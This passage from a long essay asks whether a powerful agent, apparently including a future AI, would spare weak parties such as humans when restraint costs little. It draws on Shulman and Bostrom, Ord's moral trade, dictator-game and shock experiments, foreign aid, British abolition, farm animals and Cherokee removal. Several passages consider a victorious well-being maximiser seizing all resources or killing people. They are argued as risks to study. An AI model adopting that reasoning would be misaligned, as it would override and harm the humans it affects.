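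One critic, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the original paper seems to confuse minds that individually outweigh a human with minds that do so only because there are many of them. A utilitarian can ignore this difference, but someone who compares claims one person at a time, as some contractualists do, will not let a human die so that many digital minds can each gain a little.

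The division might also be unfair to the digital minds. If there were more than 10,000 of them for every human, 0.01% would give humans more than an equal share per head. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think the arrangement is defensible as a practical compromise, and compare it to protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

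A strict maximiser of well-being would agree to the division only while it might still lose. If the alternative is a struggle in which one side ends up with everything, the scores in the table imply that the maximiser should prefer the division when humans have more than about a one in 10,000 chance of winning. Once it has won, it will take the last 0.01% as well, because doing so raises total well-being slightly and nothing in its values favours stopping at 99.99%.

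Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future that is good for both humans and digital minds, but much harder to stop one side from trampling the other later. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold an arrangement that is good for both sides. Designing someone to consent may seem wrong, as many people would feel about parents who engineered a child's desires. They reply that a child has a natural default, whereas a programmer may have to choose some preferences for a digital mind.

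### When the agent is unsure

An agent might not know which of these outlooks is correct. Suppose it is 99% confident in total utilitarianism and 1% confident in the view that it must not kill the people. What it should do depends on how it combines the two views.

One method is to multiply the value each theory assigns to an act by the probability that the theory is true, add the results, and choose the act with the highest total. If a happy life counts the same in both theories, the agent takes the galaxy, because the 10⁴⁵ lives outweigh everything else. It would do so even if it were almost certain that utilitarianism was false, since a one in 10²⁰ chance that those lives matter is worth 10²⁵ lives, ten times as many as Haggstrom allows in the preserve. Shulman and Bostrom mention this kind of result, where an agent gives everything to super-beneficiaries even though it thinks this is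 probably not the best use of its resources. They find it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set something aside for existing humans, even if it thinks humans probably have the weaker claim.

The method assumes that the theories share a scale, and someone who thinks no number of happy lives can justify a murder will reject that assumption. The agent could instead score each theory's worst option as 0 and its best as 1. If having no galaxies scores 0 on the utilitarian view, sparing the people loses one ten-billionth of a point on that view, while killing them loses a whole point on the view that forbids killing. An agent with 99 percent confidence in the utilitarian view and 1 percent in the rule against killing would therefore spare them, and it would still do so if it gave the rule only a one in a billion chance. A small sacrifice makes it much easier for a minority view to prevail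 under this scoring, but hardly any easier on a shared scale.

A third approach is to imagine a moral parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to the agent's confidence in it. Like the kind part of a divided agent, a small party loses every majority vote, but delegates who care about different things can make deals.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies such deals between people and defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about the poor. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would do this for the other's cause alone, but each thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord also describes a small party that holds the balance of power and supports several of the government's bills in return for the policy it cares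 about most.

A single delegate for the people could do the same, but only if the other delegates needed its vote. Utilitarians with 99 of the 100 seats don't. The delegate would do better if each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the seats. It could then give up its 1% chance of controlling all ten billion galaxies in exchange for a guarantee that the agent will spare one. If the delegate would have left the galaxies empty had it won, the utilitarians gain an expected hundred million galaxies and lose one.

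Ord notes that people who trade start from a default, which is what happens if they make no deal, and that moral uncertainty has no such default. Someone therefore has to decide what each delegate gets if the talks fail. Outside the agent's own mind, the default is that the agent takes everything. The people in the galaxy have nothing to offer it, so moral trade can save them only if someone with bargaining power cares what happens to them.

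The main practical objection to moral trade is that the parties may not be able to trust each other. Victoria has to believe that Paul is avoiding meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will offer them something to stop, and an agent might likewise threaten people it would otherwise have ignored. Ord replies that people would stop making such offers if they strongly believed that the offers made things worse overall.

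Escrow, legal penalties and concern for reputation can keep ordinary traders honest, but they cannot constrain an agent that already controls everything. Ord observes that, without such safeguards, most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would think it wrong to keep their side of a bargain once they had what they wanted. People who believe they must never break a promise make better trading partners. An agent that is utilitarian about everything except its promises could gain support by agreeing to spare one galaxy, and would still spare it after it had won.

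## Do people in experiments pay small costs to avoid harming others?

Experimenters can set the price of treating a stranger well and record who pays it. This fixes *c* in the condition for restraint and shows whether each person's *k* is above or below it. They usually use the dictator game, in which one person divides some money with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the result. The stranger can't retaliate or offer anything in return, so they are a weak party during the experiment.

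In the standard game, giving someone a dollar costs the giver a dollar. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied that price for 176 economics students. Each student made several decisions about how to divide between 40 and 100 tokens with a stranger, and a token could be worth more to one person than to the other. In the cheapest case, a token was worth 10 cents if the student kept it and 40 cents if the stranger received it, so giving the stranger a dollar cost the student 25 cents. In the most expensive case, it cost $4. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

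When giving the stranger a dollar cost a dollar, students gave away 23% of the money. The 34 students who faced the whole range of prices gave up 37% of what they could have kept when giving a dollar cost 25 cents, 17% when it cost a dollar, and 8.5% when it cost $4. Forty of the 176 students never gave anything, though each had at least one chance to give up a dime so that the stranger would get 30 cents.

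These averages combine people who reacted to the price in quite different ways. Besides the forty who kept everything, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more money from them. The remaining 100 came close to one of these three patterns without matching it. Andreoni and Miller fitted a function to each of these looser groups, in which the share of the money a person keeps is

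*A* / (*A* + *p*ʳ).

Here *p* is the price of giving the stranger a dollar, *A* is higher for more selfish people, and *r* describes how their spending responds to the price. Putting the fitted values into the function gives the share of its own money each group would give up.

| Group | At 25 cents | At $1 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to selfish | 32% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Close to equal payoffs | 30% | 38% | 47% |
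| Close to the highest total | 87% | 28% | 2% |

The 43 people in the first row are the most like agents with slight concern for others. At the even price, they would have looked almost the same as the forty who gave nothing, yet at 25 cents they would give up nearly a third of their money. The people in the second row spent more as the price rose, because it took more money to make the payoffs equal. Giving responded to prices and budgets much as shopping does, as Eckel (2021) notes in her review, *Giving according to GARP*.

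Some students also paid to make the stranger worse off. Andreoni and Miller fixed how many tokens each person had and let 34 students choose what a token was worth to both people, from nothing to 10 cents. A student with 10 tokens facing a stranger with 130 could earn $1 and let the stranger earn $13, or could cut both payoffs. Eight of the 34 cut both payoffs at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the stranger. They would have earned more by leaving the stranger alone, so they had some reason other than money for doing harm.

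### Money against pain

People might be more careful to avoid harming others than to help them by sharing money. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, tested this with electric shocks. According to the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, they divided 160 people into deciders and receivers who never learned each other's identity. Everyone first felt a mildly painful shock matched to their own pain threshold. Each decider then made about 150 choices between different sums of money, up to £20, and different numbers of shocks, up to 20. The money was always for the decider, but the shocks were for the decider in half of the choices and for the receiver in the other half. One choice was carried out, and the deciders knew that their choices would stay secret.

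On average, deciders gave up 20p to prevent a shock to themselves and 40p to prevent one to the stranger. They wanted 30p to accept an extra shock and 50p to inflict one on the stranger. Crockett and colleagues call this pattern hyperaltruism because people put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own. Deciders also wanted 10p more to add a shock for the stranger than they would pay to remove one. This gap fits the common view that harming is worse than failing to help, but it may also arise because people tend to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

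Hyperaltruism protects others less than the name suggests. One choice was between seven shocks with £10 and ten shocks with £15, so the larger option paid £1.67 for each extra shock. Someone who wanted 50p per shock would take the £15 and let the stranger receive three more shocks. When the same volunteers could give some of their winnings to charity, they gave an average of 20%.

The same laboratory found the effect again in the placebo groups of two drug trials (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*). The 89 people on placebo paid about 10p more per shock to spare others than to spare themselves, half the earlier difference. Citalopram, an antidepressant, raised the amount people paid to prevent a stranger's shock from 44p to 73p, and raised the amount they paid to prevent their own by about as much. Levodopa, which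 increases dopamine, removed the difference between the two amounts. If a single pill can change someone's concern for others by two-thirds, measuring that concern on one afternoon may reveal little about how they will act later.

Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, included offers that the earlier studies had left out, in which the decider would get the shock and a stranger would get the money. Their 63 volunteers at a Californian university accepted or rejected offers that combined up to $2 with shocks of varying strength. Like Crockett's deciders, they rejected more offers when a stranger would get the shock and they would get the money than when they would get both. But they rejected the most offers when they would get the shock and the stranger would get the money. The people who were most generous when it meant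 giving up money were no more willing than others to suffer pain so that a stranger could profit.

The two findings are compatible because the volunteers faced different sacrifices. An agent that spares a weak party usually gives up a gain rather than enduring pain, so the more favourable finding is the relevant one when restraint requires little sacrifice. Still, Volz and colleagues found that people ended the experiment with more money and less pain than the stranger.

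*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference through moral framing* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025) suggests that people also find it easier to forgo a gain than to accept a loss to avoid harming others. The study compared choices in which shocks would earn people money with choices in which shocks would save them from losing it. Hyperaltruism appeared when people stood to gain money but disappeared when they stood to lose it. If AIs and states resemble people in this respect, one that already thinks of the weak party's land as its own might be harder to restrain than one that regards it as a possible gain.

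In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, people who divided shocks between themselves and someone else split them about equally, with a mean of 12.16 where an equal share was 12. They favoured themselves slightly when dividing money. They were fairer than most people are in a dictator game, but not hyperaltruistic.

Studies that only ask people to imagine the shocks are less informative. In an online version described in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose less money and fewer shocks in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger, and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves. *What we say and what we do* compared imagined and real choices, and found that people with real money in front of them were much more willing to let a stranger be hurt than those who imagined the same scene.

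### Ten euros or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech told each subject in Bonn that one mouse's life depended on them, and showed them a video of a mouse being killed. When people chose alone between €10 and the life of their mouse, just over 45% took the money, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). A separate group considered a list of prices, and 27.1% of them would not let the mouse die even for €50, according to a passage of the study quoted in *Markets Tempt*. If the two groups were alike, raising the price from €10 to €50 cut the share who refused by about half.

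In the second setting, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In the third, seven buyers faced nine sellers. The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reports that 72% of people were willing to trade in the two-person market and 76% in the larger one, where the average price of a mouse fell to €5.10. According to *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk and Szech thought that traders could share the guilt and tell themselves that somebody else would do the deal if they didn't. For goods with no moral significance, they found little difference between choices made alone and choices made in markets.

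In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that Falk and Szech's lone subjects had decided once, while the traders had played ten rounds. Falk and Szech had also judged each trader by the lowest price they accepted in any round. That alone could produce a large difference, because someone with a 5% chance of giving in each round has a 40% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds.

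To separate the two explanations, Bartling and colleagues had students in Zurich decide either alone or in a market, and either once or ten times. The students could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation. The original difference reappeared, but repetition caused it, not the market. This weakens the case for relying on slight concern, because a powerful agent may have to choose restraint many times, and one lapse can be enough to kill someone.

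In a separate survey of 62 students, 61 expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. But the experiment paid for only 181 of a possible 302 operations. Selfishness may not explain all 121 that weren't funded, because most of the splits students could accept also gave money to their partner. Some of the 181 can't be credited to generosity, because many of the randomly drawn offers would have given the student deciding almost nothing.

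Both experiments also mix restraint with help. Bartling and colleagues point out that the mice were surplus animals that laboratories would have killed by default, so a subject in Bonn who refused the €10 was rescuing a mouse that would otherwise have died. The leprosy patients, too, needed help from people who had not made them ill. People might be more reluctant to kill a healthy mouse that had been in no danger.

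In a much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition makes people behave worse. They invited research teams to submit experimental designs, selected 45 at random and assigned 18,123 people among them. Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, but the effect varied widely between designs. The variation in true effects was about 1.6 times the typical statistical error of a single experiment. A result from one design, whether or not it involves mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

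### Taking money and avoiding knowledge

In the standard dictator game, the worst a dictator can do is give nothing. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List also let some dictators take money. Both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to share. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other player, 35% gave something and about 20% took the dollar. When they could take up to $5, only 10% gave anything, more than 60% took money, and more than 40% took all $5.

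Nicholas Bardsley found a similar fall in generosity in *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008), and concluded that giving in the laboratory may largely reflect people's guesses about what the experiment is for. Someone who receives money and a form for giving it away can easily infer that they are supposed to give. If the form also mentions taking money from the stranger, they already look decent if they keep their own money and leave the stranger's alone.

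The number of people who take is a better measure of restraint than the number who give. About 80% of List's dictators left the other player's money alone when they could take $1, but fewer than 40% did when they could take $5. Losing $5 would also have hurt the other player more, so the temptation to take grew faster than the concern about harm. But when both players had earned their money by working, only 28% took any and about two-thirds neither gave nor took. People seem far more reluctant to take money that a stranger has earned than money that a stranger was simply given. A weak party might therefore be safer if the agent thinks that party owns its land or its planet.

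Being watched also affects how much people give. Andreoni and Miller mention two studies in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Dictators in those studies gave away 9% and 15% of the money, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's own study. They still gave some money, so reputation doesn't explain all giving, but it may explain about half.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007) that people can also protect a good opinion of themselves by not finding out how their choices affect others. In the plain version of their game, dictators chose between $5 for each player and $6 for themselves with $1 for the other player. About three-quarters chose $5 each, giving up $1 to spare the other player a $4 loss.

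In another version, the dictator still chose between $6 and $5, but didn't know what the other player would get. The $6 option was equally likely to hurt the other player, as before, or to be better for both. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the two players' interests conflicted, only about 38% of dictators chose the fair division, roughly half the share in the plain version.

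Only a few dozen dictators took part, but later work supports the finding. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants in total. When people could choose whether to learn the consequences, 40% avoided the information, though it was easy to get, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people were told. Some of those who didn't look may have been inattentive or in a hurry. Likewise, a shopper who never asks how a chicken lived may not have thought to ask.

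This adds a condition to the argument that an agent with slight concern for others will avoid harming them when restraint takes little sacrifice. Such an agent can still do harm if it can avoid learning that its action harms anyone. These dictators could find out for free, but they risked facing an uncomfortable choice between a dollar and their conscience. Not finding out would be even easier for an agent whose side effects are hard to trace.

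### Do attitudes matter only when acting on them is cheap?

In *Green and Greenback* (2003), the sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer proposed that attitudes affect behavior less as acting on them becomes more expensive or inconvenient, which they called the low-cost hypothesis. Worry about the environment makes people more likely to recycle or buy greener products, but has much less effect on how they travel or use energy at home. Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo found the same pattern in an online experiment with real money, reported in *Experimental evidence of an environmental attitude-behavior gap in high-cost situations* (2019).

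If the hypothesis is right, it supports the premise that slight concern is enough when restraint requires little sacrifice. It is also a reason not to assume that an agent who does small kindnesses, such as sorting rubbish, will make larger sacrifices, such as giving up a flight to Thailand.

The psychologist Florian Kaiser and his colleagues see the relation differently in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research* (2010). They treat what a person does as evidence of how strong their attitude is. On this view, a stronger attitude lets people overcome greater obstacles, and attitude strength matters for easy and hard acts alike. The hardest acts therefore show who cares most, and easy acts need no separate explanation.

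Suppose that 100 people value a mouse's life at different amounts, €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and each spares the mouse if they value its life above the price of sparing it. At 50 cents everyone spares the mouse and at €200 nobody does, so knowing how much someone cares doesn't help predict what they do. At €50, it predicts exactly who will spare the mouse. People decide by the same rule at all three prices. If a survey finds a weak link between attitudes and expensive acts, it may therefore mean only that few people care enough to perform them.

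Both accounts predict that a slight concern for others can produce restraint if the price is low enough, and Andreoni and Miller's nearly selfish group behaved that way. Neither implies that everyone has such a concern. The forty students who gave nothing might have given at a still lower price, or they might have had no concern at all (a *k* of zero). We can't tell which from an experiment that tests only a few prices.

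### Small stakes among equals

The cost shares in these experiments are tiny, because we have defined cost share relative to everything the agent will ever have. A student who will earn $2 million in her life gives up one part in 20 million of it by forgoing a dime. The forty who refused would not give up a dime to get a stranger 30 cents.

Most people seem to have judged the sacrifice against the money in front of them. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away $1.46 of $6 and $2.30 of $10, or about 24% and 23%. This looks like share-based concern, and it is some evidence against the idea that people care about strangers by a fixed amount. But a few extra dollars hardly changed the students' lifetime wealth, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they owned a thousand times as much.

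The harms were small as well, because ethics committees would not approve an experiment that paid people to kill someone. This could make people look worse than they are. Someone who takes €10 and lets a surplus mouse die may refuse any sum to kill a child, either because the harm is so much greater or because they follow a rule that covers children but not mice. So we can't work out what people would accept to cause a death just by scaling up the prices they put on mild shocks.

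Other features of the laboratory probably make people look better. Crockett's deciders had felt the shock a few minutes earlier, and Volz's volunteers received shocks and money based on the choices of whoever came before them. The stranger was usually another volunteer, who could just as easily have been given the other role. Nobody had spent years commanding people who could not answer back, or had come to see them as an obstacle. After the session, deciders also went back to living under laws and among neighbours.

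A powerful agent may also be a single individual, whose behavior an average doesn't reliably predict. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away an average of 23% of their money when giving a dollar cost them a dollar, but 40 of the 176 gave nothing at any of the prices tested. If one of the 176, drawn at random, had held all the power, a weak party who depended on their generosity would have had nearly a one in four chance of getting no help.

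## What have societies given up to stop harming the powerless?

Christiano guessed that humans would devote far more than a millionth of their wealth to what weak agents want. This is a modest guess, since world output was about $117 trillion in 2025 and a millionth of that is $117 million, roughly the list price of an airliner. He added that cows obviously get only a small part of that share, and that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them get something else. He thought people would not kill cows for an arbitrarily small gain.

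### Aid and conservation

Rich countries gave $174.3 billion in foreign aid in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That is 0.26% of the donors' national income and about 0.15% of world output, or 1,500 times Christiano's millionth. Nearly all of it is help rather than restraint, since a government that gives no aid leaves poor people no worse off than before.

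Some of this aid also serves the donors. They spent 13.2% of the total on refugees inside their own borders. Ukraine received more than all of sub-Saharan Africa if money from the EU's institutions is counted, and European donors have their own reasons to want Ukraine to survive. Much aid has also come on the condition that the recipient spend it on the donor's goods. Such tied aid made up nearly a third of the total between 1975 and 1996, based on averages in Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Humanitarian aid, such as emergency food and shelter, probably brings donors the least in return. It came to $15.5 billion, which is still about 130 times Christiano's millionth.

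Aid is also some evidence that concern for strangers can be share-based, meaning that donors give a share of their income rather than a fixed sum. Donors gave an average of 0.33% of national income from 1975 to 1996, and the OECD (2026) puts the figure for 2024 at 0.34%. Norway averaged 1.00% in the earlier period and gave 1.03% in 2025. These countries became much richer in between, so the share would have fallen if they had valued the foreign poor at a fixed sum. The OECD now counts loans differently, which raises the 2025 total by 1.6% and Norway's by about 10%. The United Nations also sets its aid target as a share, 0.7% of national income, though only four countries exceeded it in 2025.

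But a share that has lasted for decades can shrink in a year. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest drop on record, while economies grew by 1.7%. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall, having cut its aid by 56.9% after a change of government. A poor country that relied on the average level of aid over the previous fifty years would have been badly prepared for this.

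Spending on nature is of a similar size. UN News (2026) reports that $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions" in 2023, about 0.2% of world output that year. Much of this spending is self-interested, because healthy wetlands and forests protect people from floods, and UN News's examples of spending that benefits nature include planting greenery to cool cities. Private companies and donors supplied only $23 billion, according to IISD's *UNEP report calls for increase in NbS investment to meet global goals*.

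In the same year, $7.3 trillion went into activities that damage nature, nearly 7% of world output. According to ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, $2.4 trillion of that was government subsidies for things like fossil fuels and farming. Governments therefore spent about eleven times as much subsidizing the damage as everyone combined spent on protecting nature. Ending a harmful subsidy would save the government money but hurt the recipients.

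Setting land aside is closer to restraint. According to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*, protected areas covered 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters in August 2026, or 18.45% including other conserved areas. Nobody knows how much income this forgoes, but a rough estimate is possible. Farming produces about 4% of world output on a little over a third of the land. If people could farm all the conserved land just as profitably, leaving it alone would forgo about 2% of world output.

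The true figure is probably far lower, because governments tend to protect mountains, deserts and ice that few people wanted to farm. Many conserved areas also let people keep using the resources there. IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* says there isn't enough data to judge how effective the protection is.

A more basic objection to counting any of this as concern for weak agents is that protecting a species is not the same as sparing its members. American wildlife officials plan to shoot up to 450,000 barred owls over thirty years because barred owls are driving out the rarer spotted owl. New Zealand aims to exterminate its rats, stoats and possums to protect its native birds. Conservationists have good reasons for these programmes, but the animals being killed gain nothing from them. A species' abundance does not show that people spare its members either, as chickens are the most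 numerous birds on Earth because people eat them.

### Britain and the slave trade

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Britain had a lot to lose, since around 1805 its ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic and its colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies, more than 800,000 people. The navy kept chasing other countries' slave ships until 1867, when Cuba banned further slave imports.

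Kaufmann and Pape estimate that all this cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year for sixty years, although the entries in their table add up to 1.95%.

| What Britain lost | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to its West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for consumers | 0.24% |
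| The business of shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |

Most of these losses came from restraint, meaning that Britain stopped doing something profitable. Only the last row, the naval budget, covers spending to protect Africans from other countries' traders, and it alone is 500 times Christiano's millionth. It is easier to establish than the largest entries, which depend on how much business Britain would have done if it had carried on.

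Britain's campaign against slavery imposed losses on nearly everyone in the country. Taxpayers had to provide £20 million to compensate slave owners, which was about 5% of a year's output according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and the government finished repaying the loan in 2015. The slaves got no compensation. Merchants and manufacturers lost customers, and about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, formed the core of the movement and shared these losses.

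British people were willing to give up a lot to end the slave trade, but they took a long time to act. By the middle of the eighteenth century most of them already thought slavery was immoral, and a court case in 1772 established that a slave who set foot in Britain became free. Yet hardly anyone campaigned against the trade before the 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says he thinks it is normal for people not to act on such beliefs, and that what needs explaining is why they ever do. In his account, the quarrel with the American colonies made slavery a political issue. British writers blamed American planters and Americans blamed British merchants, so both sides admitted that somebody was doing wrong.

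Campaigners then made the slave trade hard to ignore. They circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and in 1791 and 1792 they sent Parliament petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population. The House of Commons passed a ban, but the Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous, which delayed abolition by more than a decade.

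Kaufmann and Pape doubt that sympathy for Africans would have been enough. Many Dissenters believed that God punishes nations for their sins, and they saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system that also oppressed them. They therefore saw ending slavery as part of saving England. Dissenters were never a majority, but after the voting reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of the electorate and often held the balance between the two main parties, so governments found it safer to give them what they wanted. In terms of the earlier model, a divided agent did what its kind part favored because two larger parts were competing for that part's support.

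Kaufmann and Pape suspect that the concern needed to make a society accept such losses purely for foreigners "is virtually never available". Marginal Revolution gives a more favorable account, citing research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on parliamentary votes about whether to end the patrols, which took up over 14% of the fleet at their peak. Moral conviction was the main difference between the members who supported the patrols and those who didn't. The two accounts are compatible because people can hold a conviction sincerely and also have several other reasons for acting on it, as Brown says nearly all the abolitionists did.

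The abolitionists were less kind in Christiano's sense, which requires caring about what the weak want. Brown says none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected the freed slaves to go on working. Many Dissenters hoped to turn enslaved people into pious Christians and docile labourers. This resembles Soares's worry about agents who would rather improve the weak than listen to them. Still, freed slaves were far better off than before, even if they had to put up with missionaries, so the abolitionists' imperfect concern protected them from the worst harm.

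The concern also had a limit. Until 1846, import duties kept out most slave-grown sugar from Brazil and Cuba, and shoppers paid an extra £5 million or more a year for sugar grown by free workers. Going by Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt, that was about 1.4% of national income. Parliament then made the duties equal. Demand for slave-grown sugar rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever. For years, British shoppers helped fund the slave trade by buying this sugar while Britain paid its navy to stop slave ships.

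The patrols achieved less than their expense suggests. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that they stopped only about 10% of the traffic, and argues that the trade to Brazil ended in the 1850s partly because the Brazilian state had become able and willing to enforce its own law. A large sacrifice is good evidence that somebody cares, but not that it saves many people.

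### Farm animals

Brown compares the past acceptance of slavery to eating meat today. He claims that people know eating meat is cruel and unnecessary but carry on because "it's just what we do". Farmers keep about 27 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cattle and nearly a billion pigs at any one time. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine in ten of them chickens, most of which live in crowded industrial sheds.

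Some improvements would cost very little. Keeping hens in barns instead of cages adds roughly two cents to the cost of producing an egg in the United States. An American eats about 280 eggs a year, so a household of two or three people would pay about $14 more a year, which is 0.014% of an income of $100,000. A hen lays on most days, so two cents keeps her out of a cage for a little over a day. By comparison, Crockett's volunteers paid about 40p to spare a stranger one mild shock. But shops often add much more than two cents to the price of a cage-free egg, so shoppers give up more than the farmer does.

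Better conditions for every farm animal would cost more. An American household spends around $1,200 a year on meat, fish and eggs to eat at home. If higher standards raised those prices by half, it would pay another $600, or 0.6% of its income. Giving up meat might save money, because beans are cheaper than beef, but people would lose food they enjoy and habits they grew up with. These losses are part of *b*, the agent's benefit from the harm in the condition for restraint, but a calculation in dollars leaves them out.

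People's views on farming are hard to reconcile with what they buy. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49% of adults supported a ban on factory farming, but only about one American in twenty is vegetarian. In the same poll, 75% said that they usually bought products from animals that had been treated humanely. Most of them must be wrong, given how farmers raise most animals. Ignorance therefore explains some of the gap, but many shoppers could easily find out more and don't, like the dictators who chose not to click a button.

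There is a similar gap between how people vote and what they buy. In 2008, 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on the standard small cages for hens, when fewer than one in ten eggs sold in America came from uncaged birds. Ten years later, about the same proportion voted to require cage-free eggs and more space for pigs and calves, including for food from other states.

A person with a very slight concern for hens could sensibly vote for the ban and buy the cheap eggs. This needn't be hypocrisy, because a voter and a shopper face different prices. Someone who buys the better eggs pays the whole $14 and improves the lives of two or three hens. Someone who votes for the law pays only if it passes, and a single vote almost never decides that. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million, voting yes adds about a thousandth of a cent to the voter's expected grocery bill.

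In 2022, however, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, which would have covered imports and all kinds of farm animals. They would have had to give up much more than the Californians.

Several of the cheaper reforms have lasted. The European Union has banned barren battery cages since 2012, although it still allows larger cages with perches and nests. The US Supreme Court upheld California's law in 2023, and Californians have kept buying pork, although the price of the cuts the law covers rose by about a fifth. About two in five American laying hens lived outside cages by 2024, up from fewer than one in ten a decade earlier, partly because campaigners got supermarkets and restaurant chains to promise to change suppliers. Other promises have not been kept on time. The European Commission said in 2021 that by the end of 2023 it would propose an end to all cages, but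 it missed that deadline.

Restraint in one place can move the harm elsewhere. In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, crates too narrow for a pig to turn round in. Over the next decade its breeding herd shrank by more than a third and people ate more imported pork, some of it from farms that still used the stalls. A strong pound and outbreaks of disease also hurt British farmers. Sugar growing had moved from the British West Indies to Brazil and Cuba in much the same way. California's law avoids the problem by covering everything sold in the state.

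Male chicks are the hardest case for Christiano's claim about insignificant reasons. Hatcheries around the world kill about seven billion of them a year on the day they hatch, because they will never lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Machines can now identify the sex of an embryo inside the egg, which adds a cent or two to the price of each egg the hens go on to lay. Germany banned the killing from 2022 and France from 2023, but most countries still allow it. Saving about a cent an egg is therefore enough reason for people to kill billions of animals, though an arbitrarily small gain may not be.

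That is still far more than an AI would gain by killing us. A household that gave hens a weight of one in a million would spend ten cents a year on them, enough to improve five eggs. It would leave nearly all its hens in cages, so the cages are consistent with Christiano's estimate. But they show that a weight of one in a million is too small to protect a weak party when restraint takes at least a hundred times that share of the agent's resources, as it does for hens.

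### Land that others wanted

People want only the bodies of hens, but indigenous peoples often had land that others wanted, and they could say clearly that they wished to keep it. In the 1830s the Cherokee still held about seven million acres in Georgia and neighbouring states, about 0.6% of the territory of the United States. Some of it was good cotton land, and prospectors had just found gold there.

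Many Americans thought taking the Cherokee's land would be a disgrace. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its citizens by lottery. In 1838, the year British petitioners forced an early end to the last stage of colonial slavery, American soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

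Leaving the Cherokee alone would have required the country to give up only a small share of its land. But a Georgia farmer who won a plot in the lottery might have doubled what he owned, and he and his neighbours wanted the land far more than most people in Boston wanted to protect it. When an agent is made up of many people, restraint can fail even if it requires giving up only a small share of the total, because the few who stand to gain push much harder than everyone else.

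Governments have been more careful with peoples who hold little that anyone wants. India forbids visitors to come within five kilometres of North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants, probably fewer than 200 people, have refused nearly all contact. The island covers about 60 square kilometres, or 0.002% of India's land. India stopped sending regular expeditions with gifts in the 1990s, and when the islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, the authorities left them in peace. This is almost exactly the kind of restraint the argument describes, and it resembles the guarded planet that humans might keep under Nesov's principle of non-intervention.

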